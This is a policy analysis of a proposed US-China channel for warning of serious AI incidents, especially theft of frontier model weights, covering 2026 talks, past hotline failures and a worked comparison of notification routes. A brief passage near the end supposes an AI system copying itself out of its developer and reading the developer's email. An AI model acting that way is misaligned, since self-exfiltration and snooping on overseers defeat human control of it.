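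### What happened in November

Bessent described the channel again on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), he said the governments were setting up a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. He added that the wider dialogue was meant to protect both from new risks and prevent misunderstandings. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) gives a similar account. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the two sides had held technical-level talks but "we don't have anything to announce on it", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

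Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account was again less specific than the American one. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

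The next round of the AI dialogue was scheduled for November 27. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that both sides had confirmed the date and were preparing for it within the trade mechanism. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a November 24 opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) still described the next exchange as due that month and proposed using it to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

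Neither government appears to have announced whether the November 27 round took place or was postponed. On December 3, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* cited a South China Morning Post report that described the status of both the dialogue and the notification mechanism as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have met on the subject in Shenzhen.

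A trade dispute is one possible reason for the silence. On November 25, two days before the planned round, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on countries with excess manufacturing capacity, including 20 per cent on China. China's commerce ministry objected the next day, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. The two countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. No public evidence links the tariffs to the AI talks, and officials may have met without announcing it. But He and Bessent lead both sets of talks, so a tariff dispute could easily draw their attention away from the emergency line.

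### What the channel would cover

Officials have left most of the practical questions open.

| | What officials have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious" incidents, or ones that could affect national security | What an incident is, and whether a theft counts before anyone is harmed |
| Staffing | Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks | Which offices answer, at what hours and in which language |
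| Content | A prompt warning | Which facts a warning must include, and who may see them |
| Follow-up | Further talks, including on how to test models before release | Whether the recipient must reply, investigate or help |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) makes the same complaint about staffing and about what happens after an alert. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked AFP whether the text defined an incident, which it does not, and gave "a stolen model?" as his first example.

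Either government could probably report weight theft through the channel, though neither has promised to. EconoTimes paraphrases Bessent as saying that each side should be able to warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models, which would fit the theft of an American model. The theft of a model with strong hacking skills would also fit his earlier phrase about national security.

Commentators have mostly considered incidents other than stolen weights. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and asks how either government would convince the other that this was not an attack. The government sending that notice would be admitting what its own country's system did, and the victim could check much of the account against its own logs. A foreign government told about a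 stolen model usually has no records of its own to check the report against.

The Chinese wording may set a higher threshold. United Daily News describes the channel as one for major AI emergencies, using the term for a sudden emergency that also appears in China's domestic plans. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese authorities grade emergencies largely by the damage they do. If they graded incidents for the channel the same way, a theft that had not yet hurt anyone could fall below the threshold, as it does under the reporting laws in California and New York.

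At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting and suggested that the United States and China start by agreeing on definitions and deciding which incidents they must report. That is a sensible place to start, though Trump has rejected global regulation of AI and would probably resist mandatory reporting. Foreign Minister Wang Yi wants more than a channel. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes him as proposing that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

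### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China already have two emergency lines, one between the capitals and one, the Defense Telephone Link, between their defence ministries. Their record is poor. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the line between the capitals went unanswered in two crises. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, which Washington said was a mistake. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, a Chinese island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days.

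The military line did no better. China left it dormant in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Elmgren and Koh point out that China did not formally suspend the line either time. After the Pelosi visit, China cancelled several sets of military talks, and the line became useless as part of the same protest.

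These four cases suggest a political cause rather than a technical or staffing problem, because the silence came each time during a dispute. Chinese leaders may have been reluctant to talk before they had agreed among themselves what to say, and refusing a call is also an easy way to show displeasure. Beijing behaved this way both when it was the injured party, as in 1999, and when it had something to explain, as in 2023.

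A notice of stolen weights could still get through if the channel carried text. A telephone call fails when one side refuses to pick up, but a written message arrives whether or not anybody replies, and an automatic receipt would show that it had reached the other terminal. Washington would not know whether a Chinese leader had read the message, but it could later prove that it had sent the warning, which matters if Beijing blames it for an attack.

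The existing lines are also slow. Elmgren and Koh report that a call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice. A thief needs far less time than that to spread copies of a model.

Military contacts had improved by late 2026. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and officials met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. The two militaries are working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it. These talks do not cover AI models, but they show that officials can keep discussing a narrow subject while their governments quarrel over trade and chips.

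### The design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Elmgren and Koh, researchers at IAPS, have published the most detailed public plan for a channel. They propose a dedicated line for warning of time-sensitive AI incidents, separate from the existing hotlines, which they consider too slow, too short of technical expertise and too exposed to politics. One of their three opening examples is non-state actors stealing frontier weights and spreading them around the world.

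The line would be bilateral, voluntary and limited to technical facts about the incident, and officials would not use it to trade intelligence or make accusations. A three-tier framework would set out when officials use the line and how they respond at each level, and a standard template would specify what a notice contains. The two governments would renew the arrangement periodically and could add subjects or other countries later.

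Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests frontier models. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and a new AI centre could copy its staffing, with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. They propose that the foreign ministry lead on the Chinese side together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, which could also lead alone. They prefer civilian offices because Beijing tends to cut off military contacts first.

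The definition of an incident leaves unclear whether weight theft counts. It requires a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Officials could reasonably say that stolen weights endanger people before anyone uses them, but they could also say that a copy on a criminal's disk does not yet call for a large-scale response. Listing weight theft by name in the definition would avoid this dispute.

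Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a separate IAPS report, propose a standing body around the line. It would have four functions:

1. Agreeing on shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchanging routine information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Setting up the procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
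4. Consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, from both military and civilian bodies. Existing defence channels would handle military AI. The template is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from both countries discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and each side gains something practical.

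The maritime talks are a mixed precedent for an AI dialogue. Beijing cancelled them too after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and officials did not meet again until 2024. An AI dialogue modeled on them would probably also stop in the next crisis over Taiwan. But restarting it might be easier than setting up a new body, and whoever sent the next warning could still use the definitions agreed beforehand.

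Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue for the same sort of preparation in "Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking". Elmgren and Koh likewise want officials to use the line regularly for non-urgent messages. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers show the value of such practice, but most of their traffic came from arms control treaties, and Washington and Beijing have no comparable treaty on AI. The two governments could begin with test messages and short summaries of incidents that companies had already made public, which would give duty officers practice without revealing anything.

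Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that Washington may worry that Beijing will seek concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally at risk, and they see some signs of this already. Equal concern seems plausible for runaway agents but doubtful for stolen weights, because many of the best Chinese models are free to download and American developers have far more to lose. Most notices would go from Washington to Beijing, and American officials could come to see the channel as a favour to China, although it would also protect the United States from blame for attacks with a stolen model.

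### Who would run it

The Asia Society, a New York institution with a China research centre, thinks the bigger obstacle is that neither government has an office that can both understand an AI incident and act on it. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". CAISI has the deepest knowledge of frontier models in the American government, but it has no regulatory power and its agreements with developers are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Security agencies have the power to act but were not built to test models.

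China has a similar problem. The Asia Society counts at least eight ministries, regulators and security bodies with a stake in AI, and none has clear responsibility for judging the risks of frontier models. It expects the United States and China to need at least one to two years to build a workable arrangement, probably several technical and political channels rather than a single treaty.

IAPS wanted the State Department and CAISI on the American side and the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration on the Chinese side, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice premier for economic affairs, have led the talks so far. Both can reach their presidents quickly. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint, describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. But the Asia Society warns that his small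 staff will be stretched, and the Treasury is poorly suited to receiving technical warnings outside working hours. The governments could leave the negotiations with Bessent and He and put the incident line in a round-the-clock office such as the State Department's watch centre, with Chinese speakers on each shift.

The Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on their reliance on generalist diplomats. That is hard to establish from one case, since new presidents often drop their predecessors' initiatives regardless of who staffed them. The American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has outlasted several presidents with watch officers who are not weapons designers, though it has had treaties to give it regular work. Technical staff would still help an AI channel, because someone would have to judge whether an incoming warning was serious.

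A well-staffed line also depends on the incident reports that reach it. Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries have weak domestic systems for reporting incidents, but they would build the channel anyway because waiting for better systems could take too long.

### When the recipient may be the thief

Elmgren and Koh would leave incidents that officials clearly attribute to a hostile government to other channels. That rule is sensible but hard to apply to a theft in progress, because in the first days the developer may know only that somebody copied the files. American officials would have to decide whether to warn Beijing before they knew whether Chinese intelligence was responsible.

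Whether or not American officials send a notice, they give the thief some information. Suppose Chinese intelligence steals a model, the developer has an even chance of noticing, and American officials who learn of the theft have an even chance of suspecting Beijing at once. The officials notify Beijing only if they do not suspect it. Out of 100 thefts, 25 would lead to a notice, which would reveal that the developer had discovered the theft. The other 75 would lead to silence, 50 because nobody noticed and 25 because officials held back. A Chinese officer who heard nothing would put the chance of discovery at one in three, down from one in two.

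If Washington instead reported every theft it found, it would tip off the thief in 50 cases out of 100, and silence would mean the theft had gone unnoticed. The probabilities are invented, but the selective rule always reveals less. Its drawback is that when officials wrongly suspect Beijing, China gets no warning and may later blame Washington for an attack that criminals carried out with the stolen model.

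Officials can limit the damage by choosing what to put in the notice. The thief already knows which model it took and roughly when, so stating those facts reveals only that someone has noticed the theft. A notice to a possible culprit should leave out what the thief does not know, including how the developer found out, which copies investigators have located and whom they suspect. Sending the notice to the Cyberspace Administration would not make these details safer to share, since a sender has to assume that China's security services will read anything important that arrives there.

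A warning to Beijing meant to prevent a mistaken accusation only has to arrive before somebody uses the stolen model in an attack, which may be weeks after the theft. American officials could therefore spend the first hours asking friendly governments to delete copies, and alert Beijing once the developer had secured its evidence. This would not work if a copy were on a rented server in China, because only Chinese authorities could seize it.

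The dispute over distillation shows how little the two governments trust each other. Beijing rejected American complaints about it in April, and American agencies made new ones in their advisory of September 8. Washington still proposed the incident channel 12 days later. On November 16, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent then told CNBC that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

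Distillation complaints would be a bad use of the channel. Distillation doesn't copy the weights, the campaigns go on for months, and a developer can block the accounts involved without Beijing's help. Each complaint would also be an accusation, and after several of them Chinese officials could start to treat every message as one. The Asia Society considers cyber operations and distillation especially sensitive for the two governments. It suggests they begin with biological and nuclear misuse, since neither wants dangerous capabilities to reach third parties. The same reasoning applies to a theft by criminals or a terrorist group, which may be why Bessent began in May with non-state actors.

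Beijing's answer to a notice would tell Washington little about who was responsible. An innocent government would probably deny involvement, promise to investigate and ask how the thief got in so that it could protect its own developers from the same method, and a guilty government would have good reason to give the same answer.

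## One theft sent by four routes: a worked comparison

American officials will often have to choose a route for a notice before they know who the thief is. The invented theft below shows how much that choice matters. The times mostly come from the nuclear, health and hotline records, while the costs and probabilities are illustrative.

At 6 pm on a Friday, security staff at an American developer discover that someone has used an engineer's stolen login to copy a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Customers can already pay to use the model, but the weights are secret. The file is one terabyte, so the copying may have taken only 13 minutes. Staff can see from the logs that it went to a rented server in the Netherlands. The thief is a criminal group that wants to sell the model, though nobody in Washington knows that yet. No one has been harmed, so neither California's law nor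 New York's requires a report.

The quickest takedown would be for the developer to call the Dutch hosting company that evening and ask it to disconnect the server, without involving a government. A government notice matters if the host refuses, if the thief has moved the copy, or if the police need to seize the machine as evidence. It also matters to everyone who might be attacked with the model. Because buyers will pay less for a file that is easy to find, the group has a reason not to spread it, so a takedown could still work after a few days.

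### The time budget

The time between discovery and useful action has four parts. The first is the company's report to its own government. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report security incidents. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 sets no deadline for reporting. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report breaches, but it is not a regulator.

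The EU's voluntary code sets reporting deadlines, but they suit thefts badly. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the code allows two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A theft gets the longer five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, although a warning in the days after a theft could prevent such a disruption.

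Health officials report quickly when the danger is obvious. In the five-country study by Bochner and colleagues, 9 of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever were reported to health authorities within a day, and the slowest took two days. Only 6 of 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles were reported within a day, and the slowest took 15 days. The budget allows the developer 24 hours, which assumes that its managers will be as alarmed by the theft as a doctor would be by a haemorrhagic fever.

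Clearance time is the second part. The best figures are in *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020), which had usable dates for 232 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019. Governments took a median of three days to notify WHO after national authorities learned of an outbreak, and nine days or more in a quarter of cases. For haemorrhagic fevers, the median was one day.

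Over the same three years, the median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days to 4, while the median time to notify WHO rose from 1 day to 4, possibly because officials who hear of an outbreak earlier know less about it and spend longer checking. Better detection of model thefts could slow notification in the same way, if a government receives an early report and has nobody who can judge how serious the theft is. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the American government's AI testing centre at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

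The budget allows the three-day median for a detailed notice to every government. For a detailed notice to a rival, it allows two days, about as long as India took to explain its stray missile. For a notice to allies only, it allows 24 hours, the limit that the health rules set for notifying WHO after an assessment. The 24-hour figure is a guess, because allies publish little about how fast they share secrets. For a short alert on a form agreed in advance, the budget allows two hours, well above the 11 to 45 minutes that President Johnson and his advisers took to agree on each reply in June 1967.

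The budget allows half an hour to send the notice through a hub, including a check that it is genuine, and six minutes to send it over a direct line. Whatever the route, the recipient then gets 12 hours to read the notice and take a first step, such as obtaining a court order.

| Hours | Hub open to all | Direct line to a rival | Allies-only channel | Two-part notice: short alert | Two-part notice: details |
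|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Clearance time | 72 | 48 | 24 | 2 | 24 |
| Transmission | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Action by the recipient | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 108.5 | 84.1 | 60.1 | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| First action | Wednesday, 6:30 am | Tuesday, 6 am | Monday, 6 am | Sunday, 8:30 am | Monday, 6 am |

If Washington replaced the hub with direct lines and changed nothing else, the notice would arrive 24 minutes sooner in a process that takes four and a half days. The short alert arrives first even though it goes through the hub, because officials settled its contents before the theft. If they had also agreed in advance which details a host country receives, Dutch police could have the server's address on Saturday evening.

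Relay time matters more once clearance is fast. WHO took two days to post China's confirmation of the Wuhan outbreak in January 2020. With a similar delay, the short alert would take 86 hours instead of 38.5, more than half of it in relay. A hub would therefore need a firm rule, such as posting every authenticated alert within an hour.

A delay by the developer would matter more than all of this. If the developer took the five days that the EU code allows, every total would rise by 96 hours.

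### A rule for deciding whom to tell

For each possible recipient, a government can weigh four quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the recipient acts usefully, *B* the harm that its action would prevent, *L* the expected cost of leakage, and *E* the embarrassment or penalty for the sender. The government should notify if

*qB* > *L* + *E*.

This comparison uses *B* = 100, with *L* and *E* on the same scale. If a small group of allies has a 0.4 chance (*q*) of acting usefully, with *L* = 10 and *E* = 5, notifying them is worth 40 − 15 = +25. For a rival such as China, if *q* is 0.2, *L* is 30 and *E* is 10, the result is 20 − 40 = −20, so Washington should keep the details from Beijing. But if the stolen copy is on a server in China, only Chinese authorities can seize it. If that raises *q* to 0.6, the result becomes 60 − 40 = +20, and Washington should notify Beijing.

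At these values, telling a rival is worthwhile only if the chance of useful action is above 40 per cent. For the allies, the threshold is 15 per cent. The allies' *L* of 10 fits the earlier estimate of a roughly 10 per cent chance of a leak among five governments, if a leak would do as much harm as a good response would prevent. On the same basis, sending the details to 150 governments gives an *L* of 95. Even if one of them were certain to act usefully, the result would be 100 − 95 − 10 = −5.

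The short alert is vaguer, so *q* for a rival might drop to 0.15, but it contains little worth leaking, so *L* might drop to 3. With *E* still at 10, the result is +2, barely worth sending. But embarrassment is mostly one-off, so once 150 governments have the alert, telling one more adds almost nothing to *E*, and the result for the rival rises to about +12. The notifying government should therefore apply the rule to each extra recipient in turn and count *E* only once.

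Governments can also lower *E* by agreement. Gomez and colleagues cite the international rules for civil aviation, which require near-misses to be investigated without assigning blame. If governments treated promptly reported thefts the same way, more notices would pass the test.

The rule also ignores the harm silence might do. Suppose Beijing had a one-in-five chance of later discovering that Washington had hidden the theft, and the damage to relations would be 100. That adds 20 in favour of sending the details, which cancels the −20. All these numbers are guesses, and a government could choose values that justify what it already wanted to do. The rule is more useful if officials write down their values before a theft, when nobody yet has a reason to hide one.

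### Four different thieves

The answer can change completely depending on who the thief is. The next table applies the rule to full details, with *B* = 100 throughout. The allies' chance of acting usefully drops to 0.2 when none of them can delete the copy. *L* is 100 if a recipient is the thief.

| Who took the weights | Details to five allies | Details to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group, copy in an allied country | 40 − 10 − 5 = +25 | 20 − 30 − 10 = −20 |
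| Criminal group, copy in the rival's territory | 20 − 10 − 5 = +5 | 60 − 30 − 10 = +20 |
| The rival state | 20 − 10 − 5 = +5 | 0 − 100 − 10 = −110 |
| One of the five allies | 20 − 100 − 5 = −85 | 20 − 30 − 10 = −20 |
| An AI system that copied itself out | 60 − 10 − 10 = +40 | 50 − 15 − 20 = +15 |

Cooperation is easiest when the thief is *a criminal group*, because no government is protecting it. If the copy turns up in China, sending the details to Beijing scores +20 if criminals are responsible and −110 if the Chinese state is. The expected score is negative once the chance that the state is responsible exceeds about 15 per cent (20 ÷ 130). American officials who found a stolen American model on a Chinese server would probably put the chance higher than that, so they would often withhold the details even though only Beijing could seize the copy. They could instead send only the server's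 address, which a guilty government would already know.

*A rival state* that stole the weights should get no details, and the allies can only prepare their defences. The American agencies responded to distillation in a similar way. According to MeriTalk, their September advisory publicly named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and addressed its recommendations to American developers. An open hub would work badly because its rules would send every notice to the thief.

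If the thief is *an ally*, a message to everyone on an allies-only channel would give the thief the details. Officials may not check for this because they find it hard to imagine. The safest habit is to send details only to the governments that need them, one at a time. The Netherlands would get the server's address, and the other four would get only the short alert.

*An AI system that copies itself out* has no government behind it, so a rival has as much reason as an ally to shut it down. Copies might run on rented machines in many countries, so *q* is higher for everyone. *L* is lower for the rival, assuming that an escape route the AI found inside its developer's systems is less useful to an outside thief. *E* doubles because the developer has lost control of its product. A wide alert is most valuable in this case, but officials would have to send it over lines that the AI cannot read.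 The Hugging Face attack suggests that a system capable of escaping could also be reading its developer's email.

### The routes against the four tests

With a criminal thief, the routes compare as follows.

| Route | Speed | Trust | Leakage | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub open to all, full details | 108.5 hours | Good if hub staff can check the evidence, otherwise only the sender's word | About 95% with 150 states | Every member, rivals included, but probably not Taiwan |
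| Direct line to a rival | 84.1 hours | Low, since nobody vouches for the notice | 30% assumed | One state |
| Allies-only channel | 60.1 hours | High, from long practice | About 10% with five states | No rivals, and no help if the copy is elsewhere |
| Two-part notice | 38.5 hours for the alert, 60.1 for the details | High among recipients of the details, weak elsewhere | Little from the alert, about 2% if one host state has the details | Everyone for the alert, host states for the details |

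The two-part notice does best on speed, leakage and inclusion. Part of its speed advantage comes from preparation, and a pre-agreed form would speed up a direct line or an allied channel too. But governments could hardly agree in advance to send every state the sensitive details of a future theft. A short alert is easier to approve beforehand because it leaves those details out.

This route's weak point is trust, because a rival that receives only the alert has no more proof than it would get over a direct line. Washington could let the hub's staff examine the developer's logs and confirm the theft, but it might reasonably wait until Beijing or anyone else disputed the alert.

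### What the two-part notice contains

The short alert should fit on one page and use standard wording in agreed languages. The entries below are for the invented theft.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and version | Notice 1, version 1 |
| Sender | US focal point |
| Date of the theft | The Friday on which the developer found it |
| Model | Name, because it is on sale; for an unreleased model, its general class |
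| Dangerous abilities | Finds and exploits software flaws |
| Copy abroad? | Yes |
| Difference from a routine cyber alert | Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards |
| Action requested | Speed up patching, and contact the US focal point before blaming anyone for an attack that seems to involve the model |
| Reply | Within 24 hours, from the office that will act |

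Version numbers let the sender correct mistakes. The alert should leave out any telephone number, because a forger would supply a false one. Recipients should call the number already on their contact list.

The alert also leaves out how the thief got in, how the developer noticed the theft, where the copies are and whom investigators suspect. A state with a copy on its territory receives the copy's address, its file size and a way to recognise it. A state whose developers may have the same security gap receives a description of the gap, preferably sent straight to the developers' security teams. Each recipient names the few people who may read the information and deletes it after an agreed period.

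Keeping such lists up to date is dull but feasible. WHO's secure website for outbreak alerts has a list of approved users in each country. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which runs the system in the Americas, reports that all 35 countries there confirmed their focal points and updated their user lists in early 2024 (PAHO 2024). In 2022, 32 had done so.

### When the hub or the line fails

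If the hub has not posted the alert within an hour, the sender should send it directly to every focal point, much as the 1986 nuclear convention lets countries do with affected states. Each focal point therefore needs its own copy of the contact list, because the hub's copy may be unavailable when the hub is down.

A message that nobody reads is a more likely failure. PAHO emailed the focal points of those 35 countries in December 2024, in a test it has run since 2007. PAHO (2025) reports that 24 answered within an hour, 32 within 24 hours and 34 within 36. PAHO reached all 35 by email or telephone, but only 32 completed the test by both. If all 192 other UN members answered at the same rate, about 60 would not have replied after an hour, and somebody would have to call them. A hub with round-the-clock staff could do that more easily than a foreign ministry in the middle of a crisis. Following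 up on unanswered messages may be a better reason to have a hub than relaying them.

A political dispute can close a direct line for much longer. Washington and Beijing took 15 months to agree to restore their hotline after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. They made little use of it even then.

If a theft happened during such a freeze, the alert would need another route to Beijing. The hub could deliver the short alert, and the American embassy could hand over a paper copy. If each route missed one message in ten and the failures were unrelated, both would miss the same message one time in a hundred. In a diplomatic crisis the failures might well be related, since a government that refuses calls can also ignore written messages. A written alert from the hub would still leave a record that both the recipient and other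 members could see.

### Two objections

Excluded governments may distrust a system in which others know more than they do, and they have some reason to. Under the nuclear convention, any IAEA member can ask for the details of an accident, so a two-part notice for stolen weights would give most states less than they are used to. The best answer is to base access on a published rule, under which details go to states that host a copy or whose developers have the same security gap. Brazil would then receive them if the copy were in São Paulo, but Canada would not receive them just for being a close American ally. The sender could also tell the hub afterwards who received the details and why, so that members could check that it had followed the rule.

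That answer is incomplete, because the sender would still withhold the details of how the thief got in from any state it suspects, and that state would probably work out why. The sender can't keep those details from the thief without causing some distrust. An allies-only channel would cause more, because states outside the group would get no alert and might learn of the theft from the press.

The other objection is that an alert without details is useless. This is largely true of takedowns, which need addresses, and of unreleased models, whose abilities defenders cannot look up. Officials who received vague alerts every month might also start filing them unread, as may have happened to Norway's rocket notice.

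Still, with *L* = 3 and *E* already spent, the alert is worth sending to one more government if the chance of a useful response is above 3 per cent. A rival's useful response could be as simple as telephoning Washington before accusing anyone. Governments can keep alerts rare by limiting them to thefts of whole models with dangerous abilities, and dealing with attempted thefts and distillation elsewhere.
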